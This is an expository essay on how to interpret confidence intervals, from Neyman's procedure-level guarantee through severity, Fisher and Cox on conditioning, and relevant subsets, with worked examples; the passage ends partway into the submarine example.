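# What a Confidence Interval Promises Before the Data and After

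## What a confidence interval is, before and after the data

A confidence interval is a range of values that a researcher computes from data to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the average blood pressure in a population or the mass of a particle. It comes with a percentage, usually 95. Jerzy Neyman (1937) worked out the theory behind it in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), who criticize confidence intervals in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call them the most popular of the many kinds of interval estimate.

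The percentage describes how a method performs over many uses. If a researcher keeps using a 95 per cent method, with new data each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals will contain the true value. Statisticians agree on this. But a researcher usually has one data set and wants to know something about the one interval it produced, and statisticians have disagreed since the 1930s about whether the 95 per cent applies to that interval.

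### The basic terms

Statisticians call the unknown quantity a parameter. It is a fixed number that describes a population or a random process. Neyman's examples include the average income of people living in London in 1935 and the average lifetime of a radioactive atom. Nobody can question every Londoner, so the researcher draws a sample, a limited set of observations chosen at random. This sample is one of a great many the researcher could have drawn. For each value the parameter might have, a statistical model gives the probability of every possible sample.

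Unknown and random are different things in this theory. Neyman did not know the thousandth decimal of π, but he refused to call it a random variable because its value does not depend on the result of any experiment, as the value of a digit picked at random from the expansion would. The average income of Londoners in 1935 is also not a random variable, because it has one value, known or not. Only the drawing of the sample involves chance.

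A confidence procedure is a rule that turns any possible data set into an interval for the parameter. The rule exists before there are any data. When the researcher applies it to the observed data, it gives a realised interval, whose endpoints are two definite numbers. The coverage probability is the probability, before anyone draws the data, that the interval will contain the true value. The confidence level, or stated level, is the coverage probability that the procedure is designed to have, whatever the true value is.

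Prosper's lectures for particle physicists, *Probability and Statistical Inference*, describe a huge box of imagined experiments for each value the parameter might have. The coverage probability for a box is the fraction of its experiments whose intervals contain that box's value, and the confidence level is the smallest coverage probability over all the boxes. Nobody knows which box the actual experiment came from, so the rule for constructing intervals has to work in every box.

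Some commonly used rules do not achieve their stated coverage. Physicists who count N events often report N plus or minus the square root of N as a 68 per cent interval. This is a good approximation for large counts, but for small ones the coverage can be too low. If the true mean count is 1, the interval contains it only when the observed count is 1 or 2, which happens about 55 per cent of the time.

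### Building one interval

Suppose a researcher wants to know μ, the mean score that all the pupils in a region would get on a test. The scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 10. The researcher tests 25 pupils chosen at random, and their average score is 52.

Another 25 pupils would have given another average. Averages vary less than single scores do, though, and the model fixes by how much: the standard deviation of the sample mean is 10 divided by the square root of 25, which is 2. This figure is the standard error. So the sample mean, x̄, follows a normal distribution with its centre at μ and a standard deviation of 2. Subtract μ from it and divide by 2, and the result is

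(x̄ − μ) / 2

which follows the standard normal distribution, with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. The whole construction depends on this step. The researcher does not know μ, but the distribution of this ratio is the same for every μ, so there is no need to know it. A standard normal quantity falls between −1.96 and 1.96 with probability 0.95. Before the sampling, therefore, the probability is 0.95 that

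−1.96 ≤ (x̄ − μ) / 2 ≤ 1.96.

Multiply through by 2 and this becomes the statement that x̄ lies within 3.92 of μ. If x̄ lies within 3.92 of μ, then μ lies within 3.92 of x̄:

x̄ − 3.92 ≤ μ ≤ x̄ + 3.92.

The step is pure algebra, so the probability is still 0.95. The confidence procedure is now complete: take the sample mean, subtract 3.92 for the lower endpoint and add 3.92 for the upper. It is a case of the general formula in NIST's *What are confidence intervals?*, a page of the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation over the square root of the sample size. For an observed mean of 52, the procedure gives 48.08 to 55.92. (In practice the researcher would usually have to estimate the standard deviation from the same 25 scores, and the interval would have to be wider to allow for that.)

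In the final inequality, μ is fixed and the endpoints vary from sample to sample. Because μ is in the middle, it is easy to misread the inequality as though μ varied between two fixed endpoints. The University of Texas at Austin's teaching page *Overview of Frequentist Confidence Intervals* lists this among the common mistakes.

Neyman built his general theory on a second way of deriving the same interval. It tests each candidate value of μ by checking whether a sample mean of 52 would be among the central 95 per cent of results if that value were the true one. If μ were 50, the central 95 per cent of sample means would fall between 46.08 and 53.92. The observed 52 is inside that range, so 50 passes. If μ were 47, the range would be 43.08 to 50.92, which excludes 52, so 47 fails. The values that pass are exactly those from 48.08 to 55.92. The true μ, whatever it is, passes this test in 95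 per cent of samples, so the interval contains it in 95 per cent of samples.

### From 0.95 to 0 or 1

Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, uses a coverage indicator to track what happens when the data arrive. The indicator equals 1 if the interval contains the true value and 0 if it does not. Suppose the true mean score is 50, and four researchers each draw their own sample of 25 pupils.

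| Sample mean | Realised interval | Coverage indicator, if μ is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 52.0 | 48.08 to 55.92 | 1 |
| 47.5 | 43.58 to 51.42 | 1 |
| 54.3 | 50.38 to 58.22 | 0 |
| 49.1 | 45.18 to 53.02 | 1 |

Before the data, or ex ante, the indicator is a random variable that equals 1 with probability 0.95 and 0 with probability 0.05, so its mean is 0.95. After the data, or ex post, the indicator is fixed at either 0 or 1. Given a sample mean of 52 and a true mean of 50, it is 1. Had the true mean been 47, the same interval would have missed it and the indicator would be 0. The two descriptions use different amounts of information, but they are consistent because averaging the indicator over all the samples that could have occurred gives 0.95.

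Neither figure fits the position of the researcher, who can see the first two columns of the table but not the third. The ex ante figure of 0.95 does not take the data into account, and the ex post figure of 0 or 1 requires the true mean, which the researcher does not know. The question is what the researcher can say about the interval from 48.08 to 55.92. One familiar reply is that it either contains the true mean or does not. That is correct, but it is equally correct of any other interval, such as one from 0 to 1.

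It isn't generally safe, either, to keep 0.95 as the probability that the interval contains the true value once the interval has been computed. Morey and colleagues show this with a deliberately absurd procedure. It takes two independent measurements of a continuous quantity and reports the entire number line as the interval for the mean if the first is larger than the second, and an empty interval otherwise. Each order has probability one half, so this is a valid 50 per cent confidence procedure. Yet anyone who sees the output knows that coverage is certain if the interval is the whole line and impossible if it is empty.

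The test-score procedure provides no such clue. Every interval it produces is 7.84 points wide, and a researcher who knew nothing about μ beforehand could not tell from the data which intervals miss it. The schools disagree about how much this difference matters and what a researcher should do in cases between the two.

### What the guarantee assumes

The 0.95 figure depends on several conditions. Neyman told the practical statistician to use the method only when certain of the form of the probability law, and repeated in a footnote that the long-run frequency depends on it. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* what that condition covers in practice, which is much more than a formula.

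The stated coverage depends on the model being right, including the assumption of random sampling. Suppose the standard deviation of the scores were 15 rather than 10. The standard error would then be 3, and an interval of plus or minus 3.92 would contain the true mean only about 81 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that the standard deviation was right but the sampling tended to pick stronger pupils, so that sample means were two points too high on average. Coverage would fall to about 83 per cent. With 100 pupils instead of 25, it would fall to about 48 per cent, because the interval would shrink while the bias stayed the same. Some procedures keep close to their stated coverage when the model is slightly wrong, but how close depends on the procedure and on how the model is wrong.

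The researcher must also choose the procedure before seeing the results. Someone who computes an interval by two methods and keeps the narrower one has in effect used a third procedure, whose coverage probability may not be 95 per cent. Greenland and colleagues think researchers rarely meet this condition in full, because they invariably make many decisions about the analysis after collecting the data.

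Finally, the 95 per cent coverage rate applies to all the intervals that a procedure produces, and may not hold for those selected by their results. If a researcher runs twenty studies and publishes only the five with striking results, the rate among those five may be quite different.

When these conditions fail, the confidence level is wrong even as a long-run coverage rate, so there is little point in asking what it means for a single interval. Participants in the philosophical dispute mostly assume that the conditions hold.

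### Probability as a degree of belief

Some answers to the question use probability in a different sense. In the construction above, a probability is how often something happens in repeated sampling. Statisticians who reason this way are called frequentists. In Bayesian statistics, a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something, or ought to, so it can apply to a fixed but unknown number.

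The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability of the observed data if that value were true. (For a continuous measurement such as the mean score, a probability density replaces the probability.) In the test-score example, the likelihood is highest at μ = 52, and at μ = 50 it is about 0.61 times as high. Greenland and colleagues warn that, despite the everyday meaning of the word, the likelihood of a value is not the probability that the parameter has that value.

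The prior is a probability distribution over the parameter's possible values that does not take the data into account. It may be based on earlier evidence, a personal opinion, or a convention for representing ignorance.

The posterior is the prior distribution updated with the data. Under Bayes' theorem, the prior probability of each value is multiplied by its likelihood, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) concerns a student who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. Either she is guessing and is right half the time, or she has some ability and is right three times in four. Suppose the prior probability that she has the ability is one third, and she then gets five cups out of five right. The likelihood of that result is 243/1024 if she has the ability and 32/1024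 if she is guessing, so the probability that she has it rises to 243/307, or about 79 per cent.

A 95 per cent credible interval contains 95 per cent of the posterior probability, so someone who accepts the model and the prior can say that the parameter lies inside it with probability 0.95. A confidence interval is constructed without a prior, so it does not by itself justify that statement, though many readers think it does.

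### Four answers

Neyman held that the 95 per cent describes the procedure, and that the probability that the realised interval contains the true value can only be 0 or 1. Ronald Fisher and David Cox held that the relevant coverage rate is the one among repetitions that resemble the sample in hand. Bayesians hold that a probability for the realised interval has to come from a posterior, which requires a prior. Others, including Lee in a companion paper, *Confidence as Forecast* (2026), assign the realised interval a probability without a prior, and in ordinary cases that probability is the confidence level.

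## Neyman: the guarantee belongs to the procedure

In the 1930s, statisticians rarely published an estimate without adding "plus or minus" its standard error. Neyman concluded from this practice that they really had in mind a pair of limits between which the true value presumably lay. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, he aimed to give "presumably" an exact meaning using only probability theory, the one established branch of mathematics that dealt with such a word. He wanted to do this without adding a new principle or a measure of uncertainty in people's judgements.

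### Where the probability goes

Call the unknown constant θ, the observed sample x, and the two limits computed from it L(x) and U(x). The natural thing to ask for is a high probability, given the sample, that θ lies between the limits:

P( L(x) ≤ θ ≤ U(x) | x ) = 0.99

Neyman considered requiring that the parameter have a 0.99 probability of lying between the limits, given the sample. He attributed this requirement to a habit of thought established by Bayes' theorem and dropped it. Once the sample is observed, neither the parameter nor the limits can vary, so the probability is 0 or 1 and no choice of limits will make it 0.99.

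So he moved the requirement back to the stage at which the limits are still random. Writing X for the data that nobody has yet drawn, he asked that

P( L(X) ≤ θ ≤ U(X) | θ ) = 0.99

for every value θ might have, and whatever the values of any other unknowns in the model. What stands after the bar has changed too. The statistician now works out the probability on the supposition that θ has a particular value, and does so for each value in turn, so nobody has to say which values are plausible.

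The formulas look alike, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. Forty years later, Neyman (1977) was still warning against this in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*. Suppose the confidence level is 95 per cent and the observed limits are 1 and 3. Putting those numbers into the second formula gives a result that Neyman called absurd. If θ is 5, the formula becomes the statement that 5 lies between 1 and 3 with probability 0.95, and if θ is 2, it gives the same probability that 2 lies between 1 and 3.

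### Three steps and a thousand problems

Neyman told the practical statistician to observe the data, calculate the two limits, and state that θ lies between them. The statement has no probability attached to it. The statistician is justified in making it because the three steps together form a random experiment that produces a true statement with probability 0.99. Neyman then appealed to the law of great numbers, which he regarded as an empirical law that many experiments had confirmed. According to this law, when people repeat a random experiment often and independently, the frequency of a result approaches its probability. A statistician who always follows the steps will therefore be right about 99 per cent of the time.

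The repetitions need not come from the same study. Neyman imagined a statistician who deals with a thousand estimation problems, each with its own parameter and probability law. One might concern farm incomes and another the lifetime of an atom. Only the confidence level has to be the same. If the thousand 95 per cent intervals are independent, the number that contain their true values has a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of about 7, so it will almost certainly fall between 930 and 970. The objection that nobody runs the same experiment a thousand times therefore fails. Neyman used to hear a similar objection to hypothesis tests at conferences, and he attributed it to unfamiliarity with the central limit theorem.

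However, a success rate over a career spent studying both farms and atoms describes the career as a whole. It may reassure the statistician or an employer, but someone who cares only about the farms has no obvious reason to be reassured by correct intervals about atoms.

### The interval from 1 to 2

Neyman asked whether, once the calculation has given the limits 1 and 2, the probability that θ lies between them equals the confidence level. His answer was "obviously in the negative". The probability can only be 0 or 1, and he thought these values useless because it is simpler to say that θ is or isn't between 1 and 2.

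The procedure has a success rate, but the probability that a particular interval, such as 1 to 2, covers the true value is either 0 or 1. Similarly, a digit drawn at random from the decimal expansion of π has a definite probability of being a 7, but the probability that the thousandth decimal is a 7 is either 0 or 1. Lee (2026) calls "it either covers or it does not" a slogan and disputes that this is the only legitimate way to talk about an outcome that has occurred but that nobody has seen.

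Neyman's "no" applied only within the theory of probability he had adopted. He accepted that several theories could be legitimate even where they contradict one another, as Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry do. In the theory of Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge contemporary, earlier economic knowledge could give a statement about the average income of Londoners in 1935 a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which Neyman's theory did not allow. He thought the choice of theory was a matter of personal taste, influenced by convenience and the empirical facts.

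Neyman compared the statistician who designs the procedure to the organiser of a game of chance. In roulette, the bank has the same probability of winning whatever the gamblers bet. The bet corresponds to the value of θ, which the statistician does not control, the ball to the sample, and a win for the bank to a correct statement. The bank's owner can forecast how often the bank will win over a long series of games without knowing any of the bets. But learning that the ball has stopped at sector 1 "does not help him in any way" to guess how the gamblers have bet. Similarly, Neyman wrote, once the sample is drawn, his calculus of probability cannot determine the true value of θ.

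A case that Neyman raised in 1977 gives a more practical reason not to treat 95 per cent as the probability that the realised interval contains θ. Two statisticians analyse the same data at the same confidence level but use different procedures. One reports that θ lies between 1 and 3, the other that it lies between 4 and 5. If each interval had a 95 per cent probability of containing θ, the probabilities would add up to 190 per cent, which is impossible for intervals that don't overlap. Neyman advised the client to learn a little about the long-run properties of both procedures and make an informed choice. That is sound advice for choosing a statistician, but it would have been the same if the intervals had agreed, so it makes no use of the fact that they conflict.

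### Inductive behaviour

Neyman held that a statistician can assert that θ lies between 1 and 2 while refusing to say how probable that is, because the assertion is a kind of action. In the 1977 restatement, the statistician calculates the limits and will then "assert (or act on the assumption)" that θ lies between them. Neyman called adjusting actions to observations "inductive behavior", in deliberate contrast to Fisher's "inductive reasoning".

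Lehmann's memoir of his colleague, *Jerzy Neyman* (1994), traces the idea to a 1937 conference in Geneva and quotes a fuller defence from a 1949 congress paper. Neyman argued there that all the reasoning behind confidence limits is deductive. The statistician begins with what is known about how the data vary, then deduces which pairs of limits have the required coverage and which of those have further desirable properties. The final step, deciding to use one of these pairs, is "an act of will", like the decision to buy insurance. Fisher attacked this view, maintaining that decision-making has no role in scientific inference.

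The comparison with insurance is a good one, because people can defend insuring a house without any opinion about whether it will burn down this year. It works best where one party bears the results of many decisions. One of Neyman's examples is a clinic that measures the blood sugar of thousands of patients a year. If the clinic treats each patient on the assumption that the 95 per cent interval contains the true level, it will be wrong for about one patient in twenty, and its managers can plan for that. Each patient, however, has only one interval. Neyman's other example is a government that needs a single figure about its farms on a single date, where the only long run is the mixed one, made up of other people's problems. He was right that the coverage is the same in both cases, but it is less clear whether it gives the same grounds for acting.

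Neyman was not always so strict in practice. Mayo and Spanos, the main modern defenders of his approach, found several papers from the 1950s in which he looked beyond a test's accept-or-reject result. He argued that failing to reject a hypothesis confirms it only if the test had a good chance of detecting an error large enough to matter. Mayo and Spanos built their own account on that idea.

### Severity

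In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) propose using Neyman's probabilities, which describe how often a method errs, to judge a particular claim. They give the example of a student who gets a very high score on a hard exam. A strict follower of Neyman would credit her with mastering the material because the rule "credit everyone who scores this high" is rarely wrong. Mayo and Spanos would credit her because a student who hadn't mastered most of it would almost never have scored so well. The error rate is the same in both arguments, but the second uses it to support a conclusion about her.

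Under their general rule, a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed less well if the claim were false. They call this probability the severity.

Their example uses a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 2, which could describe the concentration of lead in blood. With 100 observations, the standard error is 0.2. Suppose the sample mean is 12.4 and the claim is that the true mean, μ, is above 12.2. The data agree with this claim. A less favourable result would be a sample mean below 12.4. If the claim were false, μ would be 12.2 or less, and the value hardest to tell apart from the claim is 12.2 itself. If μ were 12.2, a sample mean of 12.4 would be (12.4 − 12.2) / 0.2 = 1 standard error above it, so the probability of a lower sample mean, which is the severity, is 0.84. The same calculation gives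 the other figures.

| Claim | Severity, if the sample mean is 12.4 |
|---|---|
| μ is above 12.0 | 0.98 |
| μ is above 12.2 | 0.84 |
| μ is above 12.4 | 0.50 |
| μ is above 12.5 | 0.31 |
| μ is above 12.6 | 0.16 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the same data runs from about 12.0 to 12.8. The claim that μ is above 12.5 has low severity, and so only weak support, because a sample mean of 12.4 or more would turn up 69 per cent of the time even if μ were only 12.5. A reader might overestimate that support because the interval contains 12.5. Mayo and Spanos object that an interval does not distinguish between the values inside it, whereas severity varies from one value to the next.

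Severity also depends on the exact result, not only on which side of a preset cutoff it falls. A conventional test of the hypothesis that μ is at most 12 would reject it if the sample mean were above roughly 12.4, so it would not reject it at either 11.8 or 12.39. But the claim that μ is at most 12.2 has a severity of 0.98 if the sample mean is 11.8 and 0.17 if it is 12.39.

These figures are severities, not probabilities that the claim is true. Mayo and Spanos attach severity to the test, the result and the claim together, and describe it as a measure of how well probed the claim is. Here severity and probability differ only in interpretation, because a Bayesian whose prior was spread evenly over the whole number line would get exactly the numbers in the table. Accepting 0.84 as a severity means agreeing only that the data tested the claim fairly stringently, which is not a basis for offering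 odds on it, as a probability would be.

This comes closer than Neyman to what the researcher wanted, which was something to say about the data in hand. It adds the principle that a claim deserves credit when the method would probably have exposed it if it were false. The principle is plausible, and the exam makes it more so, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics of coverage. In *The Error Statistical Philosophy*, Mayo and Spanos (2021) still keep Neyman's behavioural reading for the contexts that suit it.

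Using severity as a rule for accepting claims also raises a technical problem. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* argues that severity does not converge on the truth unless the threshold changes with the sample size. Suppose the data are normal, μ is exactly 12, and a researcher accepts any claim with a severity of at least 0.95. The researcher will then accept the false claim that μ is above 12 in 5 per cent of studies, whether they have a hundred observations or a million. Mayo and Spanos could reply that they recommend reporting how large a discrepancy the data support, which would be tiny with a million observations.

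### A guarantee that costs nothing

The standard test of Neyman's position is an absurd procedure like the one Morey and colleagues devised, which reports either the whole number line or the empty set. Not Stats Chat's *Confidence intervals* (2019) gives a 95 per cent version that ignores the data, in which one rolls a twenty-sided die and reports the empty set if it shows 20 and the whole line otherwise. As John D. Cook notes in *Universal confidence interval*, the output is no help in learning about the parameter.

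Neyman's justification applies to the die without any change. The three steps form a random experiment in which the probability of a correct statement is 0.95, so by the law of great numbers about 95% of the statements will be correct in the long run. His comparison with a gaming bank fits less well. The die is like a wheel with twenty sectors, on nineteen of which the bank wins whatever the gamblers have bet, and on one of which it loses whatever they have bet. The bank's record over many games is as predictable as before. But although the ball is still no help in guessing the bets, as Neyman remarked, an owner who sees where it has stopped now knows who has won without knowing a single bet.

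His definition rules out the crudest form of the trick. He required every possible sample to leave at least one value of the parameter inside the limits, and he discarded a system of intervals in one of his own examples because some samples would have left none. But a procedure can easily get round this requirement. With the 25 test scores, whose standard deviation is known to be 10, it could report the sample mean alone, as an interval of zero width, whenever the first pupil beats the second by more than 23.3 points, and the whole line otherwise. The first pupil wins by that much 5 per cent of the time, whatever the regional mean is. The sample mean has no chance of being exactly right, so the coverage is exactly 95 per cent. The procedure satisfies Neyman's definition because no report is empty and he allowed infinite limits.

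In *Elbar Grease*, Mayo (2011) replies to critics who laugh at attaching 95 per cent confidence to an interval that is certain to contain the true value. She says they assume that the confidence level is meant to be the probability of the interval, which error statisticians deny. On her reading, a whole-line interval means that the data have ruled out no value with severity, which can be worth knowing. She quotes David Cox and David Hinkley, who wrote in a 1974 textbook that such an interval can be "a strong statement about the limitations of the data". She gives the example of the red-shift experiments on general relativity, which turned out to be unable to distinguish between rival relativistic theories of gravity.

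That is a good answer when the interval is wide because the data are poor. It doesn't justify using the die, which would give the whole line just as often if the data were excellent. A severe tester can reject the die because its result would have been the same had the claim been false, but this objection relies on severity and not on the 95 per cent coverage.

### The reply from optimality

Neyman never thought coverage was enough. In 1937 he also wanted an interval to contain false values as rarely as possible, and he called a system of intervals "shortest" if no other system at the same level covered any false value less often. The die does badly by this standard because it covers every false value 95 per cent of the time. The ordinary interval for the test scores does far better. If the true mean is 50, it contains the false value 55 in about 29 per cent of samples and the false value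 60 in about one sample in a thousand.

*Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* also proves that shortest systems generally don't exist for the smooth probability laws statisticians mostly use, including the normal. A procedure that is best at excluding false values above the truth will be poor at excluding those below it. Neyman's substitute was the "short unbiassed" system, in which each value is most likely to be covered when it is the true one, and that probability falls as steeply as possible as the truth moves away from it. For a normal mean with an unknown standard deviation, this leads to the interval textbooks still teach, the sample mean plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error.

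The choice of criterion matters because exact coverage does not rule out odd procedures. Not Stats Chat describes a method, due to Kyle Burris and Peter Hoff, for making intervals shorter near a value that other data suggest. The method tests each candidate value separately and splits the permitted error unevenly between results that are too high and results that are too low. Its coverage holds even if the favoured value is not a sensible one. In a simulation with the true value at 0 and the favoured value at 1, 21 of 200 intervals at the 90 per cent level missed the truth, about as many as expected, but all 21 were centred on positive values. Neyman's unbiassedness condition excludes these intervals, but somebody who preferred short intervals near the favoured value and accepted longer ones elsewhere would choose them. The University of Bath's lecture notes *Confidence sets and p-values*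 go further, with a recipe for 95 per cent confidence sets that always include a value picked in advance, although their true coverage is likely to be much higher than 95 per cent and the sets correspondingly large.

Neyman gave an example of how much an optimal interval can improve on another valid one. Ten numbers are drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown θ, and the statistician wants a 90 per cent interval for θ. One interval runs from 1.54 to 2.86 times the average of the ten numbers. Another runs from the largest number to 1.26 times that number. In 100 simulated experiments, both intervals contained θ about 90 per cent of the time. The second is much narrower, with an average width of about 0.24 times θ, compared with 0.65 times θ for the first.

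The example also shows, though Neyman didn't mention it, that a procedure with 90 per cent coverage can give an interval that we can tell from the data is wrong. Suppose the ten numbers average 30 and the largest is 95, which is unlikely but possible. The first procedure gives an interval from 46 to 86. But θ cannot be smaller than the largest observation, so it must be at least 95 and the interval is certainly wrong.

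Choosing the narrower procedure removes this problem, but it was chosen for its average performance. Neyman's criteria, like coverage itself, average over all the samples that might have occurred. A procedure can do best on such an average while covering the true value more often for one kind of sample than for another, and a researcher who can see which kind she has knows something the average leaves out. Fisher thought this knowledge should change which repetitions one counts.

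## Fisher and Cox: count only repetitions like the sample in hand

Ronald Fisher at first counted repetitions much as Neyman later did. In 1930, seven years before Neyman's *Outline*, he published a method for finding limits to an unknown quantity, in which the percentage was a frequency among all possible samples. Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, finds this early version almost indistinguishable from Neyman's. In 1933 Fisher used this way of counting to distinguish his probabilities from Bayesian ones, which he wrote referred to a group of samples selected to resemble the one observed.

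Fisher changed his mind about repeated sampling under criticism. In 1936 Maurice Bartlett pointed out that Fisher's method for comparing the means of two populations had the wrong error rate under repeated sampling from the same two populations. Fisher tried several defences, and in 1939 he settled on the radical argument that what a researcher may infer from a unique pair of samples cannot depend on where other samples, absent from the data, might have come from. By 1945 he was calling repeated sampling from a fixed population an "intrusive axiom". Zabell grants that Fisher was entitled to change his mind and regrets only that he never admitted doing so.

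Fisher set out his mature view in a 1956 book. He held that to state a probability, one must name a reference set, the collection of possible cases over which one counts, and place the present case in it. He also required that the set have no recognisable subset, meaning a part that anyone can identify from the data and in which the probability is different. The procedure that reports either the whole number line or the empty set fails this last requirement.

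### Fisher against Welch

Fisher applied the idea the same year in *On a Test of Significance in Pearson's Biometrika Tables (No. 11)* (Fisher, 1956), which attacked a test by B. L. Welch for the problem over which Bartlett had criticised him. The problem is to test whether two normal populations have equal means when their standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂, are unknown and may differ. Welch divided the difference between the sample means by its estimated standard error and chose cutoffs that would keep the rate of false rejections close to the nominal one over all pairs of samples.

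Fisher looked only at pairs of samples that happen to have equal variances. Casella, in *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets* (1992), gives the central fact for two samples of the same size n. If the means really are equal, Welch's ratio in such cases behaves like Student's t, the distribution that replaces the normal when the standard deviation is estimated, but stretched by a factor that works out as

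(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2σ₁σ₂).

This factor equals 1 when the two true standard deviations are equal and exceeds 1 otherwise, so in these samples the test rejects a true hypothesis at the nominal rate or more often.

Suppose two samples have seven observations each. When their sample variances are equal, the 5 per cent cutoff in the version of Welch's test that software now uses is the ordinary t value, 2.18. If one population's standard deviation is three times the other's, the test statistic in such samples is spread 10/6 times as widely as the t distribution, and the test rejects a true hypothesis in about 22 per cent of them. The matching 95 per cent interval for the difference between the means covers it in only about 78 per cent of these samples.

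The example is less damaging than it looks. The 22 per cent applies only when the sample variances are equal, which will very rarely happen with samples of seven if the true standard deviations differ threefold. Casella also finds Fisher's reason for counting only these samples "elusive". A recognisable subset is not necessarily a sensible reference set, and poor performance on a subset that nobody has reason to single out may not be a valid criticism.

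Fisher believed that the ordinary t interval for a normal mean met his own standard of having no recognisable subsets, because the sample mean and standard deviation contain all the information in the data and nothing is known beforehand. He told George Barnard, a fellow statistician who had doubts, that this "can scarcely be disputed", but Buehler and Feddersen disproved it in 1963.

*The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) gives a sharper version of that result, due to Lawrence Brown. With two measurements from a normal population, the 50 per cent t interval runs from the smaller to the larger. Among samples whose midpoint is within about 1.2 times the interval's width of zero, the interval contains the true mean at least two thirds of the time, whatever the mean and standard deviation are. This condition favours widely spread samples, which give wide intervals.

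This error is on the safe side, since the interval contains the true value more often than its stated confidence level implies. But Fisher had justified applying the procedure's probability to a single interval by the absence of recognisable subsets, and his own favourite example had them.

### Cox's two instruments

The British statistician David Cox argued for restricting the repetitions with a much simpler example. In *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958), he imagined a random device that picks one of two normal populations with the same unknown mean θ but very different known variances. The researcher takes one observation and knows which population it came from. Later writers usually replace the populations with measuring instruments.

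Suppose a fair coin decides whether θ is measured with a precise instrument, whose readings have a standard deviation of 1, or a coarse one, whose readings have a standard deviation of 10. The interval "reading plus or minus 16.45" is then a valid 95 per cent confidence procedure. With the precise instrument, the endpoints are more than 16 standard deviations from the reading, so the interval is practically certain to contain θ. With the coarse one, they are 1.645 standard deviations away, and the coverage is 90 per cent. The two instruments are used equally often, so the procedure covers θ in 95 per cent of repetitions, whatever θ is.

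It is also a strange interval to give someone who knows which instrument was used. With the precise instrument, the interval is 33 units wide, although one less than 4 units wide would have 95 per cent coverage. With the coarse instrument, the researcher reports 95 per cent confidence, but the interval covers the true value 90 per cent of the time.

Cox's remedy is to calculate the interval from the distribution that the observation came from. It is then the reading plus or minus 1.96 with the precise instrument, and plus or minus 19.6 with the coarse one. Each interval has 95 per cent coverage, so Neyman's guarantee still holds for the mixture, and the percentage is now also true of the instrument actually used.

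Most people who use statistics already reason this way in similar cases. Berger (2003), in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, describes an assay that sometimes uses 10 samples and sometimes 20, depending on whether an employee is off sick. Virtually everyone, he writes, would base the error rate on the number actually used rather than average over the two. Similarly, a study that regresses income on age usually draws people whose ages are a matter of chance, but the standard analysis takes the observed ages as given.

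Cox showed that this restriction can make a test less likely to detect a real effect. Suppose the hypothesis is that θ is 0, and the alternative that matters is θ = 10. A test that works within each instrument rejects the hypothesis when the reading is more than 1.64 standard deviations above 0. It has a 5 per cent rate of false rejections with either instrument, and overall it detects a true value of 10 about 63 per cent of the time. The best test over the whole experiment instead rejects above 12.8 with the coarse instrument and above 5 with the precise one. Its overall rate of false rejections is still 5 per cent, but it detects a true value of 10 about 69 per cent of the time.

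Intervals show the same effect. The smallest average width at 95 per cent overall coverage comes from using plus or minus 2.72 with the precise instrument and plus or minus 16.77 with the coarse one. These intervals average 19.5 units wide, about a tenth narrower than Cox's, which average 21.6. The narrower intervals have 99.4 per cent coverage for precise readings and 90.6 per cent for coarse ones.

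The gain comes from letting nearly all the permitted errors fall on the coarse readings, where each one helps most. A laboratory that answers for all its readings together might reasonably accept that trade-off, in the spirit of Neyman's clinic. Cox accepted the unconditional test if the aim is to follow a rule with given long-run properties, though he doubted that these were sensible properties to want. If the aim is to say "what we can learn from the data that we have", he thought it "surely no good". The person with the coarse reading would be accepting a weaker guarantee because the reading could have been a precise one.

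### Ancillary statistics and relevant subsets

The outcome of the coin is the simplest example of an ancillary statistic, an idea of Fisher's. A statistic is anything that can be calculated from the data. It is ancillary if its distribution is the same for every value of the unknown quantity θ:

P( a(X) = a | θ ) does not depend on θ, for any value a.

For a continuous statistic, a density replaces the probability. The coin has no bearing on θ, but it determines how informative the reading is about θ. Cox's general advice was that the reference set should consist, as far as possible, of observations that match the one obtained in every respect that doesn't help distinguish between values of θ.

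Cox added the condition that the ancillary statistic be part of the minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary of the data that keeps all the information about θ. This excludes irrelevant detail such as the order of two independent measurements, which is ancillary but not part of the summary. An interval based on the summary therefore cannot use the trick of reporting the whole line if the first measurement is the larger.

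A relevant subset is a recognisable subset that shows the stated level to be off in one direction, whatever the truth is. In Berger and Wolpert's formulation, let C be a procedure with coverage probability 1 − α for every θ, and let A be a set of possible samples. Then A is relevant if there is some fixed number ε greater than zero such that either

P( C(X) contains θ | X in A, θ ) < (1 − α) − ε for every θ,

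or

P( C(X) contains θ | X in A, θ ) > (1 − α) + ε for every θ.

The probability on the left is the conditional coverage. For "reading plus or minus 16.45", the coarse readings and the precise readings are both relevant subsets, with conditional coverage of 90 per cent and nearly 100 per cent respectively. The fixed ε rules out subsets in which the departure from nominal coverage shrinks towards zero for some values of θ. Much of the theory of relevant subsets grew out of asking whether a bettor could exploit them.

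### The lost submarine

In Cox's example, the researcher sees how a coin landed and so knows which kind of case it is. In other examples, the data themselves contain this information. The best known of these goes back to Welch in 1939, and Morey and colleagues retell it as a story about a rescue.

A submarine 10 metres long lies on the sea floor, with its hatch halfway along. Two bubbles rise from it independently, each equally likely to start anywhere along its length. Rescuers see where the bubbles surface and want to know the position of the hatch, θ. Each bubble's position is uniformly distributed between θ − 5 and θ + 5.

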